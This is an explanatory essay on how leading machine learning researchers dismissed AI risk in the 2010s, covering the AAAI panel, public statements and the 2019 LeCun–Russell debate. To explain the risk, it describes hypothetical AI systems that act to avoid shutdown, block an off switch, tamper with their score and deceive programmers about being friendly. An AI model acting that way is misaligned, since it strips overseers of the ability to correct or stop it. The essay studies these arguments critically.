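# Machine learning researchers' dismissal of AI risk in the 2010s and the cost to those who took it up

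## The argument about AI risk and the state of machine learning around 2012

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. In the 2010s, several of the best-known researchers in machine learning (ML), the part of AI that builds systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, publicly dismissed the idea. Some younger researchers who took it seriously feared that raising it would hurt their careers. Few ML experts then worked on AI safety, which is research to make AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, do what people intend. Opinion in the field has since changed a great deal. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks, both began warning of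 the danger in 2023.

Prominent researchers' public statements are easy to check, but the effect on careers is harder to establish because much of the evidence is testimony, often from people recalling events a decade later.

### The argument in steps

The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote in the early 1950s that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex). The version circulating around 2012 owed most to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had taught at the University of Illinois, and to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set it out at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

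The argument about AI risk starts from the claim that people can in principle build human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most intellectual work about as well as a person, and later superintelligence, which does nearly all of it far better. The claim does not require predicting when either will be built.

Now suppose that engineers build such a system as an agent. The agent uses a model of the world to predict the outcome of each available action, scores each outcome against a numerical objective, and takes the action with the highest score. A more capable agent predicts better and finds more options, so it reaches higher scores, but nothing in this procedure leads it to revise the objective.

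That objective is hard to write down. Bostrom's example, which the charity evaluator GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) retells, is an AI that manages a factory and has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Its owners also want a habitable planet, but they did not think to write that into the goal, and anything they left out doesn't count toward the AI's score. GiveWell stressed that the AI could understand its owners' wishes perfectly and still act on the goal they gave it, a point critics often missed.

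The last step is that almost any objective gives an agent reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources. Suppose the factory system expects to make a million more paperclips if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off, and puts the chance of a switch-off at 10 per cent. An action that cuts this chance to 1 per cent raises its expected output by 90,000 paperclips (0.09 × 1,000,000), so the system will take it unless some other action scores higher, even though nobody programmed it to want to survive. It has the same kind of reason to acquire metal, energy and computing power, including resources that people need. A writer quoted by Econlib (2016), an economics site, argued that a paperclip maximiser would also have reason to improve itself and to persuade its programmers that it was friendly.

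Each step of the argument can be disputed. GiveWell conceded that developers might build powerful tools before they build agents, that narrower systems might radically change the world before fully general ones arrive, and that a system with a bad objective might tamper with its own score instead of taking over. Greater intelligence might also confer less power than the argument's proponents suppose. GiveWell still thought the risk plausible enough, and the stakes large enough, to favour preparing for it.

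People often conflated the argument with the "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. An explosion would make the danger worse by leaving little time to correct mistakes, but the steps above do not depend on one, so dismissing an explosion as absurd does not refute them.

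### Two communities

Around 2012, the people working on this argument were a small circle of philosophers, writers and mathematicians. Their two main institutions were Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded as the Singularity Institute and which was renamed in 2013. Even in 2015, GiveWell put the annual budget of each at only about $1 million. MIRI's research leaned towards mathematics, formal logic and philosophy. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript of a meeting with a funder, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own and that he did not expect this to change. He planned to gather people who could map the theoretical problems, and to find the money to pay them.

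The circle's audience was mostly futurists. On Halloween 2009, for example, Shane Legg, then a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people at a meeting of UKH+, a British transhumanist group. Wood (2009) recorded these details two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*.

Academic machine learning was a far larger field, and most of its members worked on well-defined tasks such as classifying documents or recognising speech. They measured progress in percentage points on shared data sets. Neural networks were unfashionable in the field. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. Through the 1990s and 2000s researchers found networks with many layers hard to train, and rival methods with tidier mathematics did as well or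 better on the data then available. A few groups kept working on neural networks, including Hinton's in Toronto and Bengio's in Montreal.

Neural network researchers were still on the margins of AI in 2012, when Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won an annual contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They entered a many-layered network that they had trained on 1.2 million images. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for about 15 per cent of the test pictures, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Deep learning, the name for machine learning with many-layered networks, dominated AI within a few years. The researchers whom journalists later asked about AI risk had therefore only recently gained their standing in the field, which might have made them sympathetic to another unfashionable idea, or protective of that standing.

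The 2012 result did not immediately change minds about danger. In January 2013 the philosopher Huw Price urged readers of *The New York Times* to take the risks of machine superintelligence seriously. Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, replied the same day on a machine learning group's blog that he was "not remotely worried", and cited his months of hard work on an AI algorithm. It is one blog post, but it shows why working researchers were usually confident. They struggled daily to get their systems to do anything, so they found it hard to fear that the systems would become too capable.

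### Why human-level AI was a disreputable subject

AI researchers had made large promises before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government's research council that the field had failed to deliver, and Britain cut its support; the American defence research agency cut its own in the same decade. Money returned in the early 1980s for "expert systems", programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as rules, but dried up at the end of the decade when these proved brittle and costly to maintain. Researchers call these collapses "AI winters". Many who lived through the second one began describing their work as machine learning or pattern recognition and avoided the term "AI". In their view, a colleague who forecast human-level AI was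 repeating the mistake that had twice cost the field its funding.

AI risk also had awkward associations. Films had made the rebellious machine a stock villain, and in the 2000s the inventor Ray Kurzweil drew a large following with his forecast of a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence would transform human life. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, said in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that "technologists are replacing religion" and compared such ideas with the Rapture.

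The founders of DeepMind, the London company that set out in 2010 to build AGI, have described the scepticism they met. On *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), the company's own programme, Legg recalled that ten or twelve years earlier "the whole notion of AGI was lunatic fringe", and that people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away. He said this had happened to him several times, and that some of the same people later applied to DeepMind for jobs. He told TIME in 2023 that he used to raise AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". His co-founder Demis Hassabis had professors who were sceptical of his passion for AI, particularly of his pursuing it in a private company, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024).

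These are the memories of men whose company had since become famous, and stories of early scorn are more pleasant to tell after success. DeepMind's early fundraising gives them some support, because Hassabis was looking for money among futurists despite his academic record. In *DeepMind and Google* (2019), Hodson described him stalling on stage before saying "AGI" at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, where other talks had titles like "AI against Aging". Hodson reported that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million.

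Legg's colleagues rolled their eyes at the claim that AGI was possible soon, and he was trying to build it, not criticizing it. Human-level AI was a disreputable topic whether the speaker hoped for it or feared it. Anyone who wanted to discuss AI risk had to start by treating human-level AI as a real prospect, and so took on that disrepute from the start.

### The 2008–09 AAAI panel

The profession examined the question once, before deep learning's success. In 2008 Horvitz convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, with Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chair. Horvitz told The New York Times that the field would have to make some statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people alarmed by intelligent machines. AAAI's published membership list has 25 names, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became prominent public sceptics,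 but nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

The panel worked in three groups, on long-term control, nearer-term problems, and ethics and law. After months of discussion by email and telephone, its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had debated the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975. The co-chairs chose the site partly because of that earlier meeting, but thought the two cases very different. The biologists had faced sudden advances and a moratorium on research, whereas AI researchers openly found the pace of their field "somewhat disappointing", as Horvitz and Selman (2009) observed in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

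The members agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle. Campbell (2009) reported in *Smart machines*, for *New Scientist*, that their estimates of when it would arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. They were sceptical overall of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control, but they wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could assess how likely one was. The control group proposed telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning its attention to shorter-term problems.

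That advice was more confident than the reasoning on record justified. Campbell's stated reason for doubting an intelligence explosion was that no existing project looked likely to produce a self-improving system. This is relevant to timing but does not address the problem of badly specified objectives. Horvitz and Selman reported scepticism about loss of control but gave no argument for it. They called their report interim, and AAAI's page for the panel lists no later one. A low likelihood, stated without a time limit, is also hard to reconcile with a range of dates that began at 2029.

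Horvitz and Selman named no dissenters, but David McAllester, head of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and chair of the control group, came closest to being one. In July 2009 he told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that machines might out-think people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. Fortnow (2009) reported this in *The Singularity* but disagreed, because he believed that people think in ways computers never can and that a singularity would never come. McAllester also told a Pittsburgh newspaper that machines able to design better machines would pose an "incredibly dangerous scenario". But he expected early AGI to be safe and to provide a test bed for later precautions. It is not known whether he pressed any of these views on the panel. He later wrote on his blog that "most computer science academics dismiss any talk of real success in artificial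 intelligence", and by 2024 he was teaching the subject. *AI Safety* (McAllester 2024), a lecture for his deep learning course, opened with a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

Hibbard (2010) objected openly from outside the panel. His opinion article, *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, quoted the "low likelihood" passage and said that the panel, like Kurzweil, was wrongly soothing the public.

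About five years after Asilomar, Selman recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had felt no great urgency. Warnings had come from outside AI, and members had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". By the time of the slides, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Horvitz meanwhile persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year programme of studies on AI and society. Its suggested topics included loss of control, and Horvitz wrote in the founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that such anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". He thought research might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or show how to make them less likely.

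### Main events, 2009 to 2023

- February 2009: The AAAI panel meets at Asilomar; its interim report follows in August.
- November 2010: Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind.
- 2012: Hinton's team wins the image-recognition contest with a deep neural network.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
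- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, issues an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial.
- July 2015: A second open letter calls for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.
- December 2015: Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others launch OpenAI.
- March 2016: DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol.
- June 2016: Researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
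- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- May 2023: Hinton leaves Google and speaks publicly about the dangers of AI.
- May 2023: Leading AI researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

That statement came fourteen years after the panel's reassurance, and for much of that time AI safety had little of the machine learning expertise that was transforming the rest of AI. How much did machine learning researchers stay away because of stigma, the expectation that anyone who took up the subject would look unserious, and how much because of choices safety researchers made?

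## What leading researchers said in public, and the arguments they gave

Most of the best-known dismissals of AI risk date from late 2014 to early 2017. Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had begun to warn in the press that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and journalists asked people who built AI systems whether they agreed. Interviewers often asked about demons and killer robots, and the researchers answered those questions. Even so, they gave several arguments, some of which have held up much better than others.

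### The statements

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (November 2014; republished on Robohub) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He called such worry "pure fear mongering".

Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel and now ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote in December that the popular dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He thought expecting AI to pursue purposes of its own was "like saying a calculator will start making its own calculations". Extracts from his essay appeared in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

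Andrew Ng, another member of the panel, had built AI systems at Google and was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In late February 2015 he told the news site Fusion, in a remark that people still quote, that he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said an evil AI might appear in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". The interview is still available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*.

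Ng repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016, the day after AlphaGo's first win over Lee Sedol (US time). Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that he did not object to others starting a committee on the subject, but said "I don't want to be on it". He made the comparison again in a talk at Stanford's business school that Lynch (2017) wrote up the following March.

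Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and later shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was milder at first. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), he said that people would eventually build machines that rival human intelligence. He did not believe in Kurzweil's singularity, because progress that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens. A participant in a 2015 online discussion, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), summarised a talk in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near, but that Musk was right that important issues would arise once it was. According to the summary, LeCun thought people should discuss those issues but not act on them yet.

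Bengio took a similar position in January 2016. He told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that people were "grossly overestimating" the field's progress and that the machines were "still so stupid". Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI. "Absolutely," Bengio replied. "We ought to be talking about these things." He worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over.

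Hinton is the hardest of the group to classify. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, described Hinton at a Royal Society meeting, where he predicted that human-level AI would come "no sooner than 2070". When the reporter asked whether people could control such a system, Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents, and said that less intelligent things had "not a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. In March 2016 he told Maclean's, in *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ*, that AI was like a mechanical digger, which can knock your head off, but that it would be silly not to develop one. In January 2017 he said in *Four Questions For* (2017), an interview first published by the technology site Gigaom, that he was "not too worried about the popular fantasy" of evil robots taking over. He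 was much more worried about what a Hitler or a Mussolini might do with an army of intelligent robots.

Hinton had accepted one of the main premises of AI risk by 2015, eight years before he began to warn the public. He seems to have been calm because he believed the danger was far off, as he offered no reason to think a superintelligence would be safe.

### "Not now", "never" and ridicule

Almost all of these researchers said that AI risk was not worth working on yet, not that it was unreal. Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil one day. Etzioni, in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* (2016), said of doom on a thousand-year horizon, "Absolutely it's possible". According to the January 2016 discussion post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, Ng thought human-level AI absurdly remote, whereas LeCun and Bengio thought it far from imminent but approved of people thinking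 about it. LeCun came closest to calling the idea false when he said in 2019 that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

These distinctions rarely reached readers. In May 2015 the economics blog Marginal Revolution ran *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, which contrasted Etzioni, Ng, LeCun and Michael Littman of Brown University with Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, none of whom had worked on AI. Littman said that predictions of "computers suddenly waking up and turning on us" were not realistic. LeCun said that most people who asked whether an AI might remove its own safeguards were not AI researchers "or even computer scientists".

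An argument from credentials carries some weight on timing, because experience of how slowly systems improve is relevant evidence, but none on whether a machine with a badly specified objective would resist correction, which is a matter of logic and design. Some experts also took the risk seriously. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, was publicly warning about it by 2014.

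Some of what the sceptics said was mockery. Etzioni guessed that Hawking talked about AI because black holes got boring after a while. Brooks told his readers to "Chill". Ng's Mars line is harder to classify, because it makes a real argument about priorities but does so by comparing AI risk to a problem that only a fool would work on. One participant in the 2015 online discussion thought Ng's statement that he did not know how to work productively on the problem was accurate. Another feared that the remark would push the subject back towards being a "weird problem only weird people will spend time worrying about".

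### Human-level AI is too distant

Brooks and Ng relied mainly on timing. Their argument has three premises:

1. Human-level AI requires scientific advances that nobody yet knows how to make.
2. Such advances will take many decades, and probably centuries.
3. Nobody needs to work today on a danger that remote.

It follows that AI risk can wait.

The sceptics had good evidence for the first premise. Brooks pointed out that a deep learning system could label a picture of a cat without any idea of what a cat is, and that a Roomba does not know that people exist. Ng observed that translation programs had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. In 2015 Etzioni's institute offered $50,000 for a program that could take a standard eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for several months, and none scored above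 60 per cent, even on the multiple-choice questions alone. Hinton put the number of adjustable connections in the human brain at about 1,000 trillion. The largest artificial networks of 2016 had about a billion, or one-millionth as many.

The second premise was much weaker, because researchers can know that pieces are missing without knowing how long it will take to find them. Brooks himself cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts' predictions looked no different from other people's. He concluded that nobody knows and everybody guesses. That is a fair reading, but it counts against his own "few hundred years" as much as against a forecast of twenty years. Hinton, who refused to predict more than five years ahead, was more consistent when he said he would not rule out human-level AI in his lifetime.

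Recent forecasts by specialists gave further reason for caution. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said it would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years, before machines could describe the content of an image. A month later, as The New Yorker recounted, Google announced a network that captioned photographs. Poggio replied that the system only associated objects with words and did not understand them.

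Russell warned AI researchers that breakthroughs "can happen overnight", using an example from nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper the next day, was irritated by it, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out on a walk.

Russell's story shows that an expert's confidence is weak evidence that a breakthrough is far off, though not that one is close. He chose a case that suited him, and Herbert Simon's failed forecast of 1965 could be used to teach the opposite lesson. Together the two cases support uncertainty, which is enough reason to take AI risk seriously. Russell argued that nobody needed to prove there would be a catastrophe, only to give a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility", as quoted in *Stuart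 Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on extinction risks. David McAllester, of the AAAI panel, told The New Yorker that he would not claim to be 99 per cent certain of being safe for fifty years: "That feels like hubris to me."

The third premise leaves out how long the safety work would take. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 30 years, and expects that learning to control it will take 25. If it does arrive by then, researchers must start within five years to be ready in time. Bostrom feared that solving the control problem would take longer than building the AI. The sceptics did not estimate how long the safety work would take, so even an accurate forecast of when human-level AI would arrive would not have told them when to begin.

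By the end of 2026, AI has reached most of the milestones that the sceptics themselves named. In 2016 Etzioni said that no program could do what a ten-year-old does, "pick up a book, read a chapter and answer questions". Bengio wanted a program that could do this with a single paragraph. Language models now do it with whole books. They also complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Brooks thought that people would have to be "spectacularly lucky" to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard by the mid-2040s. Hinton expected human-level abilities only from networks with as many connections as the brain, but models with about a trillion connections, a thousandth as many as the brain, already have many of those abilities.

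Physical skill has come more slowly, as a roboticist might have expected. In November 2026 Robohub noted that a new report from the hundred-year study of AI that Horvitz founded lists embodied AI (AI that acts through a robot or other body) among the field's open grand challenges. Hinton's 2070 and Etzioni's "at least 25 years", a figure he took from a survey of AAAI fellows, could still prove right if human-level AI has to include physical skills such as making an omelette. The forecast of "centuries" was never justified and now looks badly wrong. The first section's argument about how AI might cause a catastrophe does not require AI to have such physical skills.

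### Nothing useful can be done yet

Ng's other point, that he saw no productive way to work on the problem, did not depend on the timing argument. The reasoning was that an engineer has to know roughly how a machine works to make it safe, and in 2015 nobody knew how human-level AI would work. Research done that early would probably be wasted, and the same people could do something useful instead. LeCun made the same argument in 2019, writing that without "a hint of a beginning of a design", people were "arguing about the sex of angels".

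The comparison with overpopulation on Mars supports waiting only if advanced AI would go wrong as slowly and visibly. Overpopulation there would build up over generations, so the settlers would see it coming and could respond with measures that people already understand. Those who worried about AI risk denied that AI would fail this way, because they expected a capable system to have reasons to hide its faults and resist correction. The comparison therefore assumes an answer to the main question in dispute. It also ignores the investment in AI. Nobody in 2015 was close to settling Mars, but companies, as Russell observed, were "putting billions of dollars" into the breakthroughs that human-level AI would need.

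Russell's more technical reply was that some problems do not depend on a system's design. Almost every AI system then in use pursued a fixed objective that its makers had specified. If engineers keep building systems this way and make them better at achieving their objectives, mistakes in those objectives become more dangerous, whatever algorithm the systems use. Researchers could therefore study how to build systems that do not take their stated objective as final, without knowing how a superintelligence would work internally.

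In the 1990s Etzioni co-wrote a short paper on how to keep software agents from doing harm, but, according to The New Yorker, he concluded that the long-term problem was too remote to think about productively. By 2016 he was calling for research on "AI guardians", programs that would monitor other AI systems for illegal or unethical behaviour. He had loan applications in mind, but this was still research on supervising AI, and he thought people could start it at once.

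A weaker version of Ng's argument holds. Research on machines that do not exist is hard to test, and a researcher who cannot tell progress from failure may spend years on the wrong problem. That was a reason to choose questions that existing systems could help answer, but not a reason for the whole field to wait. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out questions that ML researchers could study with the methods they already used.

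### Intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate

One argument for dismissing the risk was that an intelligent machine would have no wish to take over. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador gave the fullest version in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which Scientific American published on 26 September 2019. They argued that animals want to survive, and some want to dominate, because natural selection favoured ancestors with those instincts. AI systems are not produced that way, so they need not have such instincts. Intelligence, they wrote, is only a means to whatever goal a system has, and it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do".

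Zador and LeCun supported this with examples from animal behavior. Orangutans are highly intelligent and live largely alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate in groups without clear hierarchies. Males of both species fight over mates, which suggested to the two researchers that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

Etzioni reached the same conclusion by distinguishing intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals. He argued that a system can have plenty of intelligence without any autonomy. In an October 2017 lecture he described AlphaGo as "a fancy calculator" that did not even know it had won. Ng and Littman made the point more loosely, saying that AI was not on a path to sentience or about to wake up.

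Much of this is right. Intelligence and goals are separate, and Bostrom's own argument depends on this, since his paperclip maximiser is highly intelligent but has a pointless goal. But the sceptics also needed to show that a machine would seize power only if it had an instinct for power or had chosen its own goals. The factory AI in the first section has neither an instinct for power nor goals of its own choosing, and it still has reason to avoid shutdown. A machine can also defeat a person without being aware of it, as AlphaGo did when it beat Lee Sedol.

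Years before the *Scientific American* article, Russell had said that an AI with the wrong objective could do harm without malice or consciousness. "The primary concern is not spooky emergent consciousness," he wrote, but "the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of goals that may not match human values. FHI, Bostrom's institute, republished the passage.

Etzioni's distinction also had a practical weakness, because engineers can add autonomy, and customers will pay for software that carries out a long task without supervision. AI companies now sell agents that browse the web, write and run programs, and send email for a user. The evolutionary premise also fits current systems less well than it fit AlphaGo. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, much of it about people who want to stay alive and get their way, so they could pick up something like those motives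 without natural selection.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry was still defending this argument in 2026. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by the website Human Progress, he argued that people who expect machines to want to survive are wrongly treating them like evolved organisms. He wrote that a properly designed system has conditional goals that people control from outside, so it need not develop ambitions of its own. This argument is better than the one about horns because it rests on design, but it depends on what counts as "properly designed".

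### The 2019 exchange

In the days after *Don't Fear the Terminator* came out, LeCun, Russell and Bengio argued on Facebook about instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. A reader later copied the thread into *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

LeCun posted the article, and a commenter objected that he had never addressed this claim. Russell then offered a short proof using a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that lead to new states with known probabilities, and some states bring a reward. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off before it does so, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

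Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 5 per cent chance that the person intervenes. The robot's expected reward is 0.95 if it leaves its button alone and 1 if it presses it. It will press the button however small the chance of intervention, and Russell stressed that it does so without hatred, emotion or any built-in survival instinct.

Bengio asked LeCun to respond. LeCun said that he understood the argument and thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" whose inhabitants were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He had several objections:

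- The robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
- Any competent designer would include terms in the objective to prevent harm, and a way to add more when unforeseen problems appeared.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable.
- A second AI, built only to stop a rogue one, would beat it if the two had similar computing resources.

Zador added that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate, so it would seldom be a robot's best plan.

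Russell's model can include these objections. If pressing the button carries a 10 per cent risk of retaliation that stops the robot, pressing yields 0.9, so the robot does better by leaving the person alone. A penalty of 0.1 for harming people has the same effect. LeCun and Zador were therefore right that murder does not follow from every goal. But the robot can still gain up to 0.05 by keeping itself switched on in some other way, such as blocking access to the switch, if the risks and penalties of doing so come to less than 0.05. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that a machine nobody can turn off is "one of the things we are trying to avoid".

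Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the discussion, asked why anyone would build a coffee machine without teaching it that coffee is not worth a life. She called value alignment, the task of giving machines goals that match human values, "still a research challenge", but she was more optimistic than Russell about solving it. Richard Mallah replied that there were too many such exceptions to write down one by one, and that people had strong incentives to sell AI before it was safe enough.

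LeCun compared safeguards to brakes on a car. He wrote that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts, and that engineers corrected these faults. Facebook, he wrote, had likewise stopped maximising clicks, and later time spent in its app, after side effects appeared. The argument, probably the one that comes most naturally to an engineer, is that faults appear while they are still small and people have the ability and the reason to correct them, so nobody needs to solve the problem in advance. Brooks took a related view on EconTalk's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), suggesting that intelligent machines would arrive slowly enough for people to adapt.

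Russell thought the Facebook example proved his own point. LeCun had said that only a very stupid designer would give a powerful machine the wrong objective, but LeCun's own company had given one to a system that reached billions of people. Facebook fixed it, which supports LeCun, but only after the system had pursued the wrong objective on that scale. Russell also cited fossil fuel companies. He argued that nobody had designed them to threaten humanity, yet in pursuing profit they had outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to restrain them.

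Bengio, acting as moderator, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell was not. With about 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 7.7 million expected deaths, so people who agree about the odds could reasonably disagree about whether to act. The two sides also disagreed about the odds. LeCun thought everyone could accept that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective, so people must be able to update it and must do so when harm appears. But he doubted that anyone would inadvertently build a powerful system with a bad objective that was "(somehow) un-modifiable".

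LeCun and Russell disagreed mostly about how a machine could come to have an objective that nobody can change. LeCun treated this as a strange design error. Russell's coffee robot shows why it might arise without one. If someone changes a system's objective, the system will do worse on its original objective, so it has a reason to prevent the change. LeCun replied that engineers could alter the machine's firmware directly, but they could do so only as long as the machine let them or could not stop them.

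Russell's preferred remedy, which Bengio praised, was to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 2. If it leaves its off switch alone and the owner, who knows which case is true, switches the robot off in the bad one, the expected value is 6. Such a robot has an incentive to keep its switch working, provided that it treats the owner's judgement as reliable.

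LeCun also argued that hardly any AI was autonomous, since systems learned their task in advance and then carried it out. This was a fair description of AI in 2019, but AI agents have since made it out of date. Bengio's last comment in the thread is the best reply to the engineers' argument. He argued that the mistakes of weak agents do limited, local damage, but as agents become more powerful, they get better at exploiting gaps in their objectives and each gap does more harm, until there may be little time to react. Correcting faults after they appear works well when people survive the faults and the machine does not resist correction, as is the case in most of engineering.

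Nobody in the thread changed sides. Bengio agreed with LeCun that all this was "quite different from the terminator scenarios" in the media, but added that it was "not too early" to start thinking about the problem. A later critic, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, agreed more often with Russell and Bengio but thought that LeCun and Zador had made some good points, and that confusion was "thick in the air". Even so, the thread was one of the few occasions in the decade when a leading sceptic answered the argument about objectives in public and at length.

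### Distraction from present harms

Ng, Etzioni, Bengio and Zador all said that other problems deserved more attention than a possible AI takeover. They argued that AI was already threatening jobs and making unfair decisions, and that armies would soon use it in weapons. Because public concern and research money are limited, they said, speculation about a takeover drew both away from these harms and should stop. Ng, who made the charge most sharply, said at Stanford that talk of evil AI helped to "whitewash" the problem of job losses, and that Silicon Valley needed to own up to its part in causing them. He wrote on the question site Quora, in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, that such fears were already causing leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom".

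The present harms were real. Etzioni described how a bank's software could discriminate without seeing an applicant's race, by using postcodes and other data as a substitute. But neither he nor Ng gave evidence that talk of AI risk had reduced work on such problems, and the main AI risk institutes had small budgets, so little money could have been misallocated. Bostrom had the opposite fear, and told The New Yorker that interest in nearer problems might "swallow up the concerns for the longer term".

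Present harms and the feared future ones also overlap. Etzioni's loan program predicts who will repay, as its designers asked, but in a way they did not want. In 2019 Russell used similar cases, including photo-labelling errors and social media feeds that maximised clicks, as small examples of the fault he feared in more powerful systems. The complaint about distraction has some force when a committee or researcher has to choose between topics. But as a reason for nobody to work on AI risk, it depends on the timing argument, because a present harm clearly takes priority only if the other danger is remote.

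### Bad regulation and another AI winter

Etzioni warned in 2014 that if "unjustified fears" led people to constrain AI, they could lose advances that would save lives. Hinton told Maclean's that the main question should not be how to "cripple this technology" but how to improve politics so that people could not misuse it. Delay does cause harm, and a death that a better diagnosis would have prevented matters as much as a death in an accident. But Etzioni assumed that the fears were unjustified, so his argument cannot help to settle whether they were. If they were justified, some constraint may be worth the delay.

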